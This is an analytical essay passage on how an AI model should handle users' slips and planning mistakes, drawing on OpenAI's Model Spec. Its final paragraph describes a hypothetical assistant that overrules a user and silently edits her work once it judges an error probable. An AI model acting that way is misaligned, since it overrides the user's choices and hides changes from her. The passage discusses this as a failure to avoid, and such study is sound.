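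In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the basis for its position. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a strong argument against overruling people's goals, but a weaker one against correcting slips. Someone who mistypes a file name hasn't made a choice to protect, and correcting the name carries out what they intended. A planning mistake falls in between, because the user chose the plan but might have chosen differently with more information. A warning gives the user that information and leaves the choice to them.

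The difficult cases are those where the assistant can't tell which kind of error the user has made, and the published guidance may not help much with them. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to make hard decisions. The Model Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

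Even a clearly stated preference about how an assistant should behave can be easy to misread. Suppose a user says that she finds questions annoying, and the assistant raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 3. With the original payoffs and no penalty for overruling her, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should correct her without asking whenever the probability of an error is above 29%. She wanted fewer interruptions but got an assistant that changes her work without telling her. To avoid this, the assistant would also need to know how much she minds being overruled.
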